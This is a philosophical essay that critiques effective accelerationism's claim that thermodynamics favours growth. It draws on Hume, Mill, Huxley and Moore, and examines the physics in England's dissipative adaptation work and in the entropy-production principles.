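In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that in every system of morality he had met, the writer reasoned about what is the case and then suddenly began to write about what ought to be. Hume pointed out that "ought" expresses a new relation, and he wanted writers to explain how they could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind.

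The first two premises of the e/acc argument describe what is the case. The conclusion contains an "ought", which can only have come from the third premise. Hume's point that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" alone doesn't refute the argument, which is valid. But it does mean that thermodynamics alone can't establish the third premise, which is the one in dispute.

Some philosophers think that an "ought" can be derived from an "is". John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows, other things being equal, that Jones ought to pay. If Searle is right, this works because people have a practice of promising, in which saying those words creates an obligation. Nobody has promised to increase entropy, so his example doesn't show that anyone ought to. Other philosophers hold that goodness is a natural property, the kind of view that G. E. Moore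 attacked with his "open question" argument. But they still have to show which property it is, and a proof that dissipation is probable would not show that goodness is dissipation.

### Mill and Huxley on following nature

John Stuart Mill asked what the advice to follow nature could mean. In "Nature", an essay published in 1874, after his death, he distinguished two senses of the word. Nature can mean everything that happens, including everything people do, or only what happens without human interference.

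In the first sense, Mill thought the advice pointless, because nobody can do anything else. In the second, he thought it irrational, because people act to change what would otherwise happen, and anyone who ploughs a field or puts on a coat is already disobeying it. He also thought it immoral, because natural events kill, starve and torment people, and he observed that nearly everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another is among nature's "every day performances".

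Verdon and Bayeslord can't be using the second sense, since they are enthusiastic about machines and count people, companies and computers as parts of nature. By that definition, a campaigner who blocks a new data centre is part of nature too. Her protest obeys the laws of thermodynamics and raises total entropy, as all human activity does. If following nature includes everything that happens, she follows it as much as the data centre's engineers do.

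The e/acc reply would be that some parts of nature show its direction better than others. The biologist T. H. Huxley discussed a similar idea in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries believed that because the struggle for existence had produced everything admirable in living things, people should let it continue in society. Huxley thought they had taken "fittest" in "survival of the fittest" to mean "best", when it means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He concluded that the ethical progress of society depends on combating what he called the cosmic process, not imitating it.

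Critics objected that human sympathy is itself a product of evolution, so people who are kind to one another are not fighting nature. Huxley accepted that, strictly speaking, ethics is part of the general process of evolution. In an introduction he added in 1894, he compared society to a garden. Nature made the gardener as well as the weeds, yet the weeds take over if the gardener stops working. This weakens his picture of a battle between ethics and nature, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to take nature as a guide, because weeding the garden and letting it grow wild would both count as following nature.

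### Why an inevitable outcome would need supporters

The movement also faces a dilemma about its purpose. Unavoidable growth will happen whether or not anyone promotes it, but if people can avoid growth, then no law of nature guarantees it and they need some other reason to choose it.

Verdon has given different answers on whether progress depends on what people do. On Manifold he called progress inevitable, tied it to the arrow of time, and said that people don't have the power to stop it. But in the same interview he described a future in which a world government takes over AI research, progress stalls, and an asteroid destroys a civilisation that never developed the means to deflect it. He also thought that outcomes would have been "pretty bad" if nobody had opposed the pessimists. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called the doom mindset destructive because people who expect a worse future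 make one more likely.

These claims can be reconciled. Verdon told Fridman that his principle is statistical and that civilisation is not on "stiff rails". A casino will almost certainly make a profit over the year, but a particular table may lose money tonight, and the dealer's skill may affect how much. Similarly, growth could be almost certain somewhere in the universe while growth here depends on what people do. The dilemma as usually stated overlooks this possibility, and a defender of e/acc can fairly reply that it is often worth helping to bring about something that is already likely.

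Whether a likely outcome is worth promoting depends on what the outcome is. Suppose that, according to physics, growth on Earth is 95 per cent likely, and a campaign could raise that to 97 per cent. Someone who thinks growth is good should join the campaign, and someone who thinks it is bad should oppose it, though both can accept the 95 per cent estimate. Similarly, if epidemiologists gave a plague a 95 per cent chance of reaching a town, the townspeople would not conclude that they should let it in.

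Verdon also offers a second reason, "accelerate or die". He argues that groups that adopt new technology will outcompete those that don't, so anyone who wants to be part of the future had better join in. This at least gives people a reason connected with something they want, since they presumably want to survive. Like a warning about thin ice, it is about the consequences of ignoring it. But the reason depends on rivals continuing to accelerate, and it would largely disappear if everyone could make a binding agreement to slow down. Verdon thinks no such agreement would hold, because the United States and China would both secretly continue, but that is a prediction about governments and has little to do with entropy.

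Verdon also does not put survival above everything else. When Steve Hsu, the host of Manifold, asked him to imagine the worst outcome of AI regulation, he described a totalitarian state that uses a single powerful AI to control what people think. He said that he would rather die than let it happen. He also expects such a state to stagnate and perish, but most people would not want to live there whatever its long-term prospects.

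### The comparison with gravity

Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing human civilisation to an equation. Verdon answered that people have to obey gravity whether or not they believe in it, and that those who test this fare badly. He thinks the same is true of thermodynamics, and says his movement only points out what is the case and tries to "chart a path forward".

The comparison is right that an economic plan will fail if it requires a perpetual motion machine, however much support it has. But someone climbing a ladder obeys gravity just as much as someone falling off a roof. A person on a roof has a reason to stay away from the edge because they don't want to break their neck. A skydiver is subject to the same law but wants to fall.

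Mill used almost the same example, a person crossing a river on a narrow bridge without a parapet. Such a person, he wrote, does well to attend to the laws of balance instead of conforming only to the law of gravitation and falling in. People can act only through laws of nature, so they need to know which ones to use, and the choice depends on their goal.

Thermodynamics also requires less than e/acc does. A living thing must take in free energy or die, and a town must have fuel or go cold, but it doesn't follow that either must take in as much as possible. A village that burned the same amount of wood every year for a thousand years would obey the second law the whole time. If growth in energy use were a physical law like gravity, this would be impossible. If the village eventually failed because disease struck the forest or a richer neighbour invaded, that would be evidence that small,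 unchanging societies are vulnerable, not that they had been violating the laws of physics.

### "Ought" as "probable"

Verdon has also responded directly to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". In a Twitter thread, he mocked critics who repeat it and claimed that one can derive what ought to be from the equations of thermodynamics. He explained in brackets that by what ought to be, he meant what is probable.

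English does allow "ought" to express an expectation. After a week of heavy rain, a householder might say that the cellar ought to be flooded by now. She means that she expects it to be flooded, not that anyone should flood it. Weather forecasters derive this kind of "ought" from an "is" every day. But Hume was asking about the sense in which people ought to keep their promises.

Hume rejected the idea that goodness is whatever usually happens. Shortly after the passage on "is" and "ought", he wrote that "nothing can be more unphilosophical" than to equate virtue with the natural. If "natural" means common, he argued, heroic virtue is as unnatural as the most brutal barbarity, because both are rare.

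Verdon admitted in the thread that he was "purposefully misconstruing" the two definitions. He then argued more seriously that they will eventually coincide. On his account, people decide what they ought to do by their values, which they get from their culture. Cultures compete, and the value systems that survive will be those that promote the growth of the people who hold them. Since he regards success in this competition as a by-product of dissipative adaptation, he expects people's ideas of what they ought to do to converge on what thermodynamics makes probable.

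### Whether surviving values are good ones

This argument no longer depends on a play on words, and some of it is plausible. A sect that forbids its members to have children will have trouble lasting. The Shakers, a celibate Christian movement, had several thousand members in America in the middle of the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. But the Shakers also believed in pacifism and the equality of the sexes, and the number of Shakers is no evidence of whether they were right about either.

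Natural selection can also spread things that are good at spreading but do nothing except harm. For example, some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which they would be better off without. A parent normally passes a given piece of DNA to half of its offspring, but a male with one copy of the t haplotype can pass it to 90 per cent or more, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Females pass it on at the usual rate. At 90 per cent for males, the average over the two sexes is 70 per cent instead of 50, so while carriers are rare, the number of copies can grow by about 40 per cent in each generation compared with ordinary DNA. With many versions of the t haplotype, embryos that inherit two copies die, so two carriers that mate lose 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of their embryos.

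Verdon could object that the t haplotype harms its hosts, whereas his claim concerns values that help their hosts to grow. So suppose two peoples of equal size live in neighbouring valleys. One considers it honourable to raid distant villages and enslave the inhabitants, and the stolen food and labour let its population grow by 2 per cent a year. The other considers this wicked and grows by 1 per cent. After 300 years the raiders will make up about 95 per cent of the combined population. Their values will have spread by helping the people who hold them to grow, as the theory requires.

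He might well predict that raiders lose in the end, since he believes that markets turn greed into something like altruism and that trade leaves everyone richer. But this is a prediction about which values will win, and it could be wrong. If raiding would still be wicked after the raiders had filled both valleys, then survival isn't what makes values good. If raiding would have become right, then any conqueror can make his actions right by conquering thoroughly enough.

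Verdon's own judgements suggest he would choose the first answer. He told Manifold that power-seeking people behave like parasites, prospering by exploiting other people's generosity, and that every species has its parasites. He also told Fridman that "parasitic ideologies" and pessimism about technology had spread like viruses. He objects to them even though, by his account, they are highly successful at spreading. A reader commenting under *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* made the point more bluntly, writing that the usual word for the entity most inclined towards growth is "cancer". Most cancers die with their hosts, so one could say that they fail in the long run, but vets also treat a dog cancer that has lasted for thousands of years by passing from dog to dog.

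The claim that beliefs about what ought to happen will converge on what is probable has a further problem. If selection would have spread a belief whether or not it was true, the belief's popularity is no evidence that it is true. The philosopher Sharon Street made a related argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006): if moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led people to them. She concluded that value depends on what living things actually value. Her conclusion doesn't help Verdon, because people value things such as their children, their friends and sleep, and hardly anyone values dissipation.

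### Where a value came from and what it is for

According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Leahy said in his debate with Verdon that he valued things like puppies, happiness and friendship rather than growth. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, and said that evolution had built that preference into humans. Leahy accused him of mixing up "is" and "ought". The commentary sides with Verdon, and it seems right about this exchange, because explaining where a preference came from is different from deriving a duty from it.

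Even if friendship spread because it helped our ancestors to survive, it would be a mistake to conclude that it matters only because it helps us to survive. A man can visit an old friend in a nursing home without thinking of his own survival, and the visit has not failed just because neither of them will have any more children.

Some critics think e/acc makes a similar mistake with energy by treating a proxy as the goal. On their account, people begin by wanting health, comfort, knowledge and company. They notice that societies with more of these things have usually used more energy, so they start to treat energy use as a measure of how well things are going. Then they forget that it was only a measure. When using more energy no longer brings more of the original goods, they pursue it anyway and begin to regard concern for those goods as sentimental.

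Verdon makes the opposite accusation. On Manifold he said that pleasure and pain are a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely a creature is to persist. Pain usually means danger, but he would rather ignore that signal and maximise persistence directly, using free energy as the measure. He compared critics who call this insufficiently human to people who shouted at Galileo for saying that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. He also said he was preparing papers on the theory with researchers from Karl Friston's school.

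Each side therefore says that the other is pursuing a proxy. The case of a woman who is dying in pain, with an hour to live, tests this. If pain mattered only as a warning that she might die, her doctor would have no reason to relieve it now, since nothing can be done about the danger. Yet nearly everyone thinks that the doctor should give her morphine. Her pain matters to her, whatever function it evolved to serve. Galileo's example doesn't change this, because people can learn that the Earth goes round the Sun and still care just as much about suffering.

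### Adding the premise that life is good

A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because, he says, the "will of the universe" is for her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. Another reader answered a similar objection about viruses by saying that e/acc doesn't mean letting nature take its course. In that reader's view, life is worth expanding, so whatever helps it is good and whatever threatens it is bad.

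This reply abandons the third premise, and the argument is much better without it:

1. Life and intelligence are good, and it is better if they continue and spread.
2. They can continue only by capturing free energy, and they are more likely to survive if they grow and adapt.
3. Therefore, agents have a reason to help them grow and adapt.

Verdon often argues like this. He told Fridman that the core thesis of e/acc is that thermodynamic adaptation produced us, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". He spoke of cherishing life as a "beautiful state of matter" and of a responsibility to future people who could exist if civilisation grew. Hume would not have objected, because the word "good" appears explicitly in the premises. Many people who don't care about entropy, perhaps including the neighbour, would accept the first premise.

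Whether nature favours life affects how hard it is to protect or spread life and what tools that requires, but the reason to do so comes entirely from the claim that life is good. If physics favoured dead planets and life was a fluke that would soon end, anyone who thought life good would still have a reason to protect it, and would probably feel more urgency. But if physics strongly favoured life and life was not good, perhaps because it contained more misery than happiness, the reason to spread it would be gone.

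Verdon sometimes supports that claim by saying we have a responsibility to extend the process because it brought us here. But a man whose grandparents met as war refugees exists because of a war, and he has no duty to start another. He may be glad to be alive and want other people to have the same chance. Those are better reasons to care about the future than any duty to the process that produced him, and he could act on them by opposing wars.

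The argument also depends on what exactly the premise says is good. Over the years Verdon has named growth, the persistence of civilisation and the capture of free energy, and at the end of the Manifold interview he called intelligence "the ultimate good". These goals can conflict. The civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues imagined, which save their energy until the universe is colder, might persist longer by growing less now. If growth were good regardless of what was growing, the comparison with cancer would be hard to reject. The premise is more plausible if it is about lives that go well, but then anyone who used it would have to ask whether each new technology made lives go well, which the appeal to physics was supposed to settle.

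If intelligence is what matters, using more energy is only one way to get it. Verdon calculates a civilisation's total intelligence by multiplying the power it uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. It could therefore double its intelligence by doubling its power or by making its computers twice as efficient, and greater efficiency needs no extra dissipation. Verdon's company, Extropic, is working on efficiency, and he hopes for a 10,000-fold improvement.

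The neighbour could accept all of this and enthusiastically support space travel, nuclear power and better computers, but he would still have no reason to burn his chairs. Burning them would use up free energy that could have kept somebody warm in winter. If life is what matters, that is a reason to keep the chairs and to ask the woman to put out her fire.

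## The physical premise that nature favours greater dissipation

The premise that nature favours greater dissipation rests mainly on Jeremy England's work. His results start from an exact relation between a process and its reverse, but each later step needs more assumptions. Ecologists and climate scientists have similarly claimed that living things tend to maximise power and that systems such as climates tend to maximise entropy production.

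### Crooks's relation

A cup that falls off a table breaks, and nobody has ever seen the pieces jump back up and join together, although the laws of motion allow it. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published a relation that gives the odds against such reversals, even far from equilibrium. For a system in surroundings at a constant temperature,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT).

Q is the heat that the system gives to its surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The reverse process is the same sequence of events run backwards, and each probability is conditional on the starting arrangement. If a molecule gives off 10kT of heat as it changes shape, that change is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. If a 200-gram cup falls half a metre and turns about one joule into heat at 300 K, the exponent is about 2.4 × 10²⁰.

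The relation compares a process only with its own reverse. A change that gives off 20kT is harder to undo than one that gives off 10kT, but it may be less likely to happen. Hydrogen and oxygen, for example, give off a lot of heat when they burn, but they need a spark to ignite.

### The 2013 bound on replication

*Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) applies this relation to things that copy themselves. It first groups the possible arrangements of molecules under descriptions such as "one bacterium in broth" and "two bacteria in broth". Averaging over all the paths from the first group to the second shows that the entropy created must be at least k times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of going from one bacterium to two, divided by the probability of going back. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's general relation from different starting assumptions.

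Suppose each replicator makes copies of itself at a rate g and falls back into its raw materials at a rate δ. The inequality then becomes

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ),

where Δs is the entropy created by one act of copying, in units of k. It includes both the heat released and any change in the entropy of the replicator and its raw materials.

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years before water breaks it. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so each replication must create at least ln 35,000 ≈ 10.5 units of entropy. The reaction gives off roughly 17kT of heat, which is enough. DNA lasts about 30 million years in water, so to copy itself as fast by the same reaction, it would have to create 26 units, more than the reaction supplies. RNA can grow faster here because it breaks down more easily, although it dissipates no more.

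The bound therefore sets a minimum on the heat a replicator gives off. A replicator that gives off more heat could in principle grow faster, but it could also give off the extra heat without growing any faster.

England also worked out the minimum heat that *E. coli* must give off when it divides. A cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, and each would take about 600 years to break unaided. From this he estimated how unlikely a new cell is to turn back into food within the 20 minutes that a division takes. The minimum came to about 42kT per bond, and real bacteria give off 220kT, less than six times as much. His 2012 preprint, also called *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, had put the minimum at 75kT and the ratio at less than three, before he changed how he estimated the chance of a cell falling apart.

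MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow?* described bacterial growth as nearly as efficient as possible, and England also found it remarkable that the bacterium gives off so little heat beyond the minimum. Such low dissipation is odd support for the claim that nature favours dissipation. England added that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster without giving off more heat. The speed of its chemical reactions probably limits its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

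### Death is not replication in reverse

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that England's bound fails to connect heat with the birth and death rates that biologists measure, because a bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen when it dies. About five *E. coli* in 10,000 die per generation. With that death rate as δ, the bound requires each division to create at least 7.6 units of entropy, which is less than a cell dissipates when it breaks down a single molecule of ATP, its usual energy carrier. England estimates that a division actually creates 3.3 × 10¹¹ units, more than 40 billion times the required amount.

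England assumed that a replicator falls apart into waste at least as fast as it turns back into its raw materials, so he could use the first rate in place of the second. Kolchinsky points out that this need not be true. Water takes about four years to break a link in RNA, but the copying reaction has run backwards at about a minute per link when enough of its by-product was present.

England's formula also faces a difficulty in principle. Suppose a molecule X copies itself by converting a raw material A, so that X + A becomes 2X. The exact reverse needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate grows with the square of their number. The formula instead gives each X a fixed chance of turning back into A by itself. If single molecules mostly turned back this way, thermodynamics would require most new X molecules to form from A unaided, and X would hardly be a replicator.

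Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, had already objected that death cannot be treated as birth in reverse. They also noted that an organism gives off heat even when it isn't reproducing. The general inequality survives these criticisms, but it does not establish a universal link between how much an organism dissipates and how well its kind does.

### Which of two outcomes is likelier

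The 2013 bound concerns a single outcome and its reversal. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two different outcomes, A or B, a system is more likely to reach from the same start. With some simplifying assumptions, they obtained

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(A)/R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the outcome. Other things being equal, disorderly outcomes are likelier.
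- R is the probability of returning from the outcome to the start in the same time. This term is positive if A is easier to return from, because low barriers make travel easier in both directions, as a low pass does between two valleys.
- Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by kT.
- Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one path to another.

Dissipation appears only in the last two terms, and the others can outweigh it. Suppose A releases 20kT more heat than B. This adds 20, but A's larger correction for variation subtracts 4. If A also has fewer arrangements, which subtracts 7, and is harder to return from, which subtracts 12, the total is −3. A is then about 20 times less likely than B, even though it dissipates more. Such offsetting is common because, by Crooks's relation, a change that releases a lot of heat is hard to reverse.

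The correction for variation can be large. If every path to an outcome releases 10kT, then Ψ − Φ is 10. If half the paths release nothing and half release 20kT, the average is still 10kT, but Ψ − Φ is only about 0.7. This is because Ψ − Φ equals minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−Q/kT), where Q is the heat a path releases, and the paths that release no heat dominate that average. Perunov and colleagues therefore state that maximising average dissipation alone does not identify the likely outcome.

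They also describe a case in which dissipation does make the difference. A particle in the middle of three states can jump left or right over barriers 10kT high. An outside force raises and lowers the left-hand barrier and the left-hand state together, so that returning to the middle is equally hard from either side. When the cycle most favours the left, a leftward jump is 148 times as likely as a rightward one and releases 5kT of heat, while a rightward jump releases none. Averaged over the cycle, a leftward jump is still 27 times as likely. The preference for the jump that releases more heat is real, but the researchers had to arrange the barriers specially to keep everything else equal.

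Perunov and colleagues raise two doubts about how useful their expression is. Calculating the chance of return requires the rates of all the transitions the system could make, and anyone who knew those could simulate the system instead. The averages can also depend on paths too rare for anyone ever to observe. Restricting the calculation to likely paths eases only the second problem. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) restates the relation as three factors, for energy, reversal and work, and claims only that the work factor "can dominate" in a driven system.

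### A heat bath and an outside drive

The expression applies to a system in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays the same however much heat they absorb. An outside drive may also act on the system, such as a changing force that does work on the system but not on the bath. Two rough examples are a dish of chemicals in a warm-water tank under a flashing lamp, and the Earth, with sunlight as the drive and cold space as the bath.

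The result does not apply to the universe as a whole, because nothing outside the universe supplies energy or takes away heat. Even if the cosmic horizon counts as a kind of heat bath, no outside drive is known. The ordinary second law still applies, but it does not favour structures that are good at absorbing work from outside. Effective accelerationists are therefore applying a result about driven systems within the universe to the universe as a whole.

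England's example of a bacterium shows that growth can be temporary without a drive. In his calculation, the cell lives on chemical energy stored in a sealed supply of broth, and he calls its growth a "mere transient". Long before the flask reaches equilibrium, the bacteria will have overgrown it, starved and fallen apart. Whether physics seems to favour bacteria may therefore depend on whether someone checks the flask after an hour or after a few centuries.

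### A plot of soil with and without a tree

Sunlight drives the Earth from outside, so a tree might seem a good example of matter organising itself to dissipate sunlight. Dark soil also dissipates sunlight. If ten square metres of it receive an average of 200 watts per square metre and reflect 10 per cent, the other 1,800 watts become heat. At 300 K, this adds 6 J/K of entropy to the surroundings every second.

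If a tree covers the same plot and its leaves reflect 20 per cent of the light, the plot absorbs 1,600 watts, which would add about 5.3 J/K a second. Photosynthesis stores perhaps 1 per cent of the absorbed energy in sugar and wood, but this too becomes heat when the tree uses the sugar or rots. On these figures the bare soil dissipates more than the tree. If the ground were pale sand that reflected 40 per cent, the tree would dissipate more than the ground. A sheet of black plastic that reflected 5 per cent would dissipate more than the soil, the sand or the tree.

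Eric Schneider and James Kay, who argued in 1994 that ecosystems develop so as to degrade more energy, also pointed out that plants stay cool by evaporating water, and a joule of heat creates more entropy if it leaves a cooler surface. If the leaves were at 295 K and the soil at 305 K, each joule would create about 3 per cent more entropy with the tree than without it. That could determine which case produces more entropy if the two were otherwise nearly equal, but here the colour of the ground has a larger effect.

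Whether a tree grows on the plot depends on seeds, rain, frost and goats. In the 2014 expression, most of these factors fall under the number of arrangements and the chance of return, which nobody can calculate for a tree. Knowing the rainfall can give a better prediction than knowing only how much sunlight each alternative would turn into heat.

### England's caveats and later simulations

England acknowledged some of these limits in a 2015 article on dissipative adaptation. A system that has absorbed a lot of work will not necessarily keep doing so. For example, a wine glass that resonates with a singer's voice absorbs energy from the sound until it shatters, and the pieces then absorb very little. He concluded that we cannot generally expect dissipation rates to rise over time. He also admitted that he had given little attention to the problem of rare paths that dissipate much less than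 average.

Two simulations support a more limited version of his idea. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) simulated particles that could react with one another while a regular outside force pushed them. Structures emerged that resonated with the force, and the extra work they absorbed helped to keep them stable. *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks* (Horowitz and England, 2017) simulated a network of randomly connected chemical reactions in which only rare combinations of concentrations received a strong push from outside. Over a long time, the network tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of that push.

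Both simulations produced a close fit between a system and its surroundings without relying on natural selection. But Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* cites the second as a reason not to read a function into such a fit afterwards. The researchers also chose the conditions in both simulations, so the results show that the effect can happen, but not how often it happens outside a computer.

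More recent work is similarly mixed. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system driven by single-photon pulses* (2025) finds that the best self-organisation in a small quantum system does not always require the most work. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) studies tiny self-propelled particles that can form either stripes or groups of three. The stripes dissipate more. Biasing the particles towards lower dissipation reliably produced the groups of three, while biasing them towards higher dissipation suppressed those groups. The same particles can therefore form ordered structures with either higher or lower dissipation.

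A stronger claim appears in *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026), which compares two possible histories by the total entropy each produces:

P(1)/P(2) ≈ e^((σ₁ − σ₂)/2).

If one history produces 10 more units of entropy than another, the formula makes it about 148 times as likely. This would come close to a law that histories with more dissipation are more likely, but the paper assumes the formula, with Crooks's relation as motivation, and does not derive it. The formula also lacks the separate terms for barriers and for the number of arrangements that could reverse the result in the 2014 expression.

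### The maximum power principle

In 1922 Alfred Lotka offered a biological reason to expect more energy use. According to *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* (2011), he reasoned that individuals that acquire energy faster have an advantage over their competitors when energy is scarce, so natural selection should push the rate of acquisition towards a maximum. The ecologist Howard Odum later generalised this into the maximum power principle, according to which the designs that prevail "maximize power intake" and use the energy in ways that reinforce production.

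Power here means useful energy per second, and maximising it is different from maximising efficiency or waste. A 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of one ohm illustrates the difference.

| What the battery is connected to | Useful power | Heat lost inside the battery | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 9-ohm motor | 9 W | 1 W | 90% |
| A 1-ohm motor | 25 W | 25 W | 50% |
| A bare wire with no resistance | 0 W | 100 W | 0% |

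The 1-ohm motor gets the most useful power. The bare wire dissipates the most energy, even if the motors' work eventually turns into heat too. *Triadic Conceptual Structure of the Maximum Entropy Approach to Evolution* (2010) nevertheless treats maximum power as the form that maximum entropy production takes in complex systems. That claim needs an argument, because the battery's useful power and its dissipation peak under different loads. The bare wire does no useful work, and an organism that worked like it would burn its food as fast as possible and starve.

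Some evidence supports Lotka's idea. *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles* (Goyal et al., 2023) models communities in which each species takes what energy it can and the species recycle nutrients among themselves. Diverse communities ended up extracting close to the maximum possible energy, about 100 times as much as random collections of species. Like Lotka's idea, this result is about the energy that organisms capture and use.

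Sloths are a problem for a simple version of the principle. They live on leaves, which provide little energy, so they move slowly and keep their bodies cool. A faster sloth might not find enough food. A defender of the principle can reply that sloths use as much power as their circumstances allow, but must then specify those circumstances independently, or any animal would confirm the principle.

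Life as a whole uses more energy than it once did. Direct competition might explain this, but *Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force* (2019) suggests that energy use may have grown without selection directly favouring it. As larger and more complex organisms evolved, those higher in the food chain could draw on energy that others had already stored.

Odum also thought that a joule of sunlight and a joule of electricity should not count equally. *Self-organization and the Maximum Empower Principle in the Framework of max-plus Algebra* (2017) describes how he converted each kind of energy into the amount of solar energy needed to make it, and proposed that systems maximise this quantity per second. He regarded this principle as a fourth law of thermodynamics. *Thermodynamics of metabolic energy conversion under muscle load* (2017) rejects that status, arguing that maximum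 power is one special arrangement of a system out of equilibrium, that later writers misunderstood Lotka, and that the best flow of free energy need not be the largest.

### Maximum entropy production

Proponents of maximum entropy production claim that a system far from equilibrium settles into whichever available state produces entropy fastest. Stanley Salthe's view of the second law as a final cause depended on a claim of this kind. The second law does not require entropy to be produced at any particular rate.

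The best-known evidence comes from climate. In 1975 Garth Paltridge divided the Earth into bands of latitude and asked how much heat the air and oceans would have to carry towards the poles to maximise entropy production. A simple version has two regions. If a flow of heat F goes from a warm region to a cold one, it produces entropy at the rate

F (1/T_cold − 1/T_warm).

The rate is zero when there is no flow, and zero again when the flow is large enough to make the two temperatures equal. Suppose the regions would differ by 60 degrees without any flow, and each watt per square metre narrows the gap by one degree. The rate is then roughly proportional to the flow times the remaining gap, so flows of 10, 30 and 50 watts per square metre give 10 × 50 = 500, 30 × 30 = 900 and 50 × 10 = 500. The maximum is at 30 watts per square metre.

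Paltridge's fuller model gave temperatures and cloud cover close to the real ones, although it included almost nothing about winds. In 2001 Ralph Lorenz and colleagues reported that similar reasoning worked fairly well for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan. These successes are impressive, but the method leaves out factors that should matter, such as a planet's speed of rotation, which affects how its winds carry heat.

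In 2003 Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle by applying E. T. Jaynes's methods to the paths that a system might follow. Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker objected in 2007 that the derivation did not hold far from equilibrium, where the principle was supposed to be most useful. Dewar later treated it as a method of inference. On that view, a failed prediction means that the scientist has left out a relevant constraint. The principle is then useful for building models, but it is no longer a claim about what nature must do.

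### Minimum entropy production

Close to equilibrium, the opposite principle can hold. Ilya Prigogine proved in the 1940s that a system settles into the state with the lowest entropy production its outside conditions allow, provided those conditions stay fixed and flows are proportional to the forces driving them.

A simple circuit can produce entropy more slowly as it settles into a steady state. Suppose two one-ohm resistors are connected in series across a 12-volt supply, with a capacitor that starts the point between them at 4 volts. The resistors then have 4 and 8 volts across them and give off 16 + 64 = 80 watts of heat. More current flows into the point between them than out of it, so the capacitor charges until each resistor has 6 volts across it. They then give off 36 + 36 = 72 watts. If everything stays at 300 K, entropy production falls from about 0.27 to 0.24 J/K per second and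 stays there.

Prigogine's theorem and the principle of maximum entropy production need not contradict each other, because the theorem compares a steady state with states that cannot last, whereas the principle often compares several states that could all last. But the evidence is mixed even on which of several lasting states prevails. *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* (2025) cites some work in which the state that produces the most entropy is the most likely, and other work in which the state that produces the least is the most stable. It calls the question "context-dependent and unresolved".

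Supporters still use stronger language. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) calls the principle a law in its title. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution of Life* (2025) applies it to the origin of life, and claims that a structure forms which produces the most entropy "among the possible modes". The principle is supposed to apply far from equilibrium, which the paper defines as a condition in which such a structure is stable. By definition, then, a structure can persist there, but the claim that it produces the most entropy still needs evidence.

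### What the physics permits

Physics allows life to arise and keep itself orderly if it has a source of free energy and somewhere to send its heat. In some driven systems, other things being equal, matter is also more likely to reach states by paths that reliably absorb work and give off heat. But other things are seldom equal, and no established law guarantees that the more dissipative of two outcomes will occur. A defender of effective accelerationism could still argue that natural selection spreads life once it exists, but this would not show that life had to begin or that intelligence had to follow.

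Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total. Its surface is darker, so it turns more of that light into heat, and as far as anyone knows nothing has ever lived there.

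## Whether a physical quantity could be what is good

Even if a law of nature guaranteed that the more dissipative of two outcomes would always occur, the woman with the bonfire couldn't deduce that anyone ought to burn chairs, for the reason Hume gave. But she could suggest, without deducing it, that goodness is the raising of entropy in the same way that water is H₂O. Chemists had to discover what water is, and perhaps nobody has yet discovered this about goodness.

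### Moore's open question

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, proposed testing any definition of "good" by asking whether something that fits the definition is good. If the definition is correct, the question should be pointless, like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*). Moore's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, applies the test to the suggestion that "good" means "what we desire to desire". On that definition, asking whether it is good to desire to desire a thing would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and Moore was sure that nobody has anything so complicated in mind.

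If "good" meant "entropy-raising", a neighbour who asked "This raises entropy, but is it good?" would only be asking whether something that raises entropy raises entropy. He is plainly asking more than that, and his listener would understand him. The same problem arises for other physical or biological terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the question also stays open for whatever is "more evolved" or "more unified".

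Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define. Shackel (2021) explains that Moore took "good" to be either complex, meaningless or simple, and thought he had ruled out the first two.

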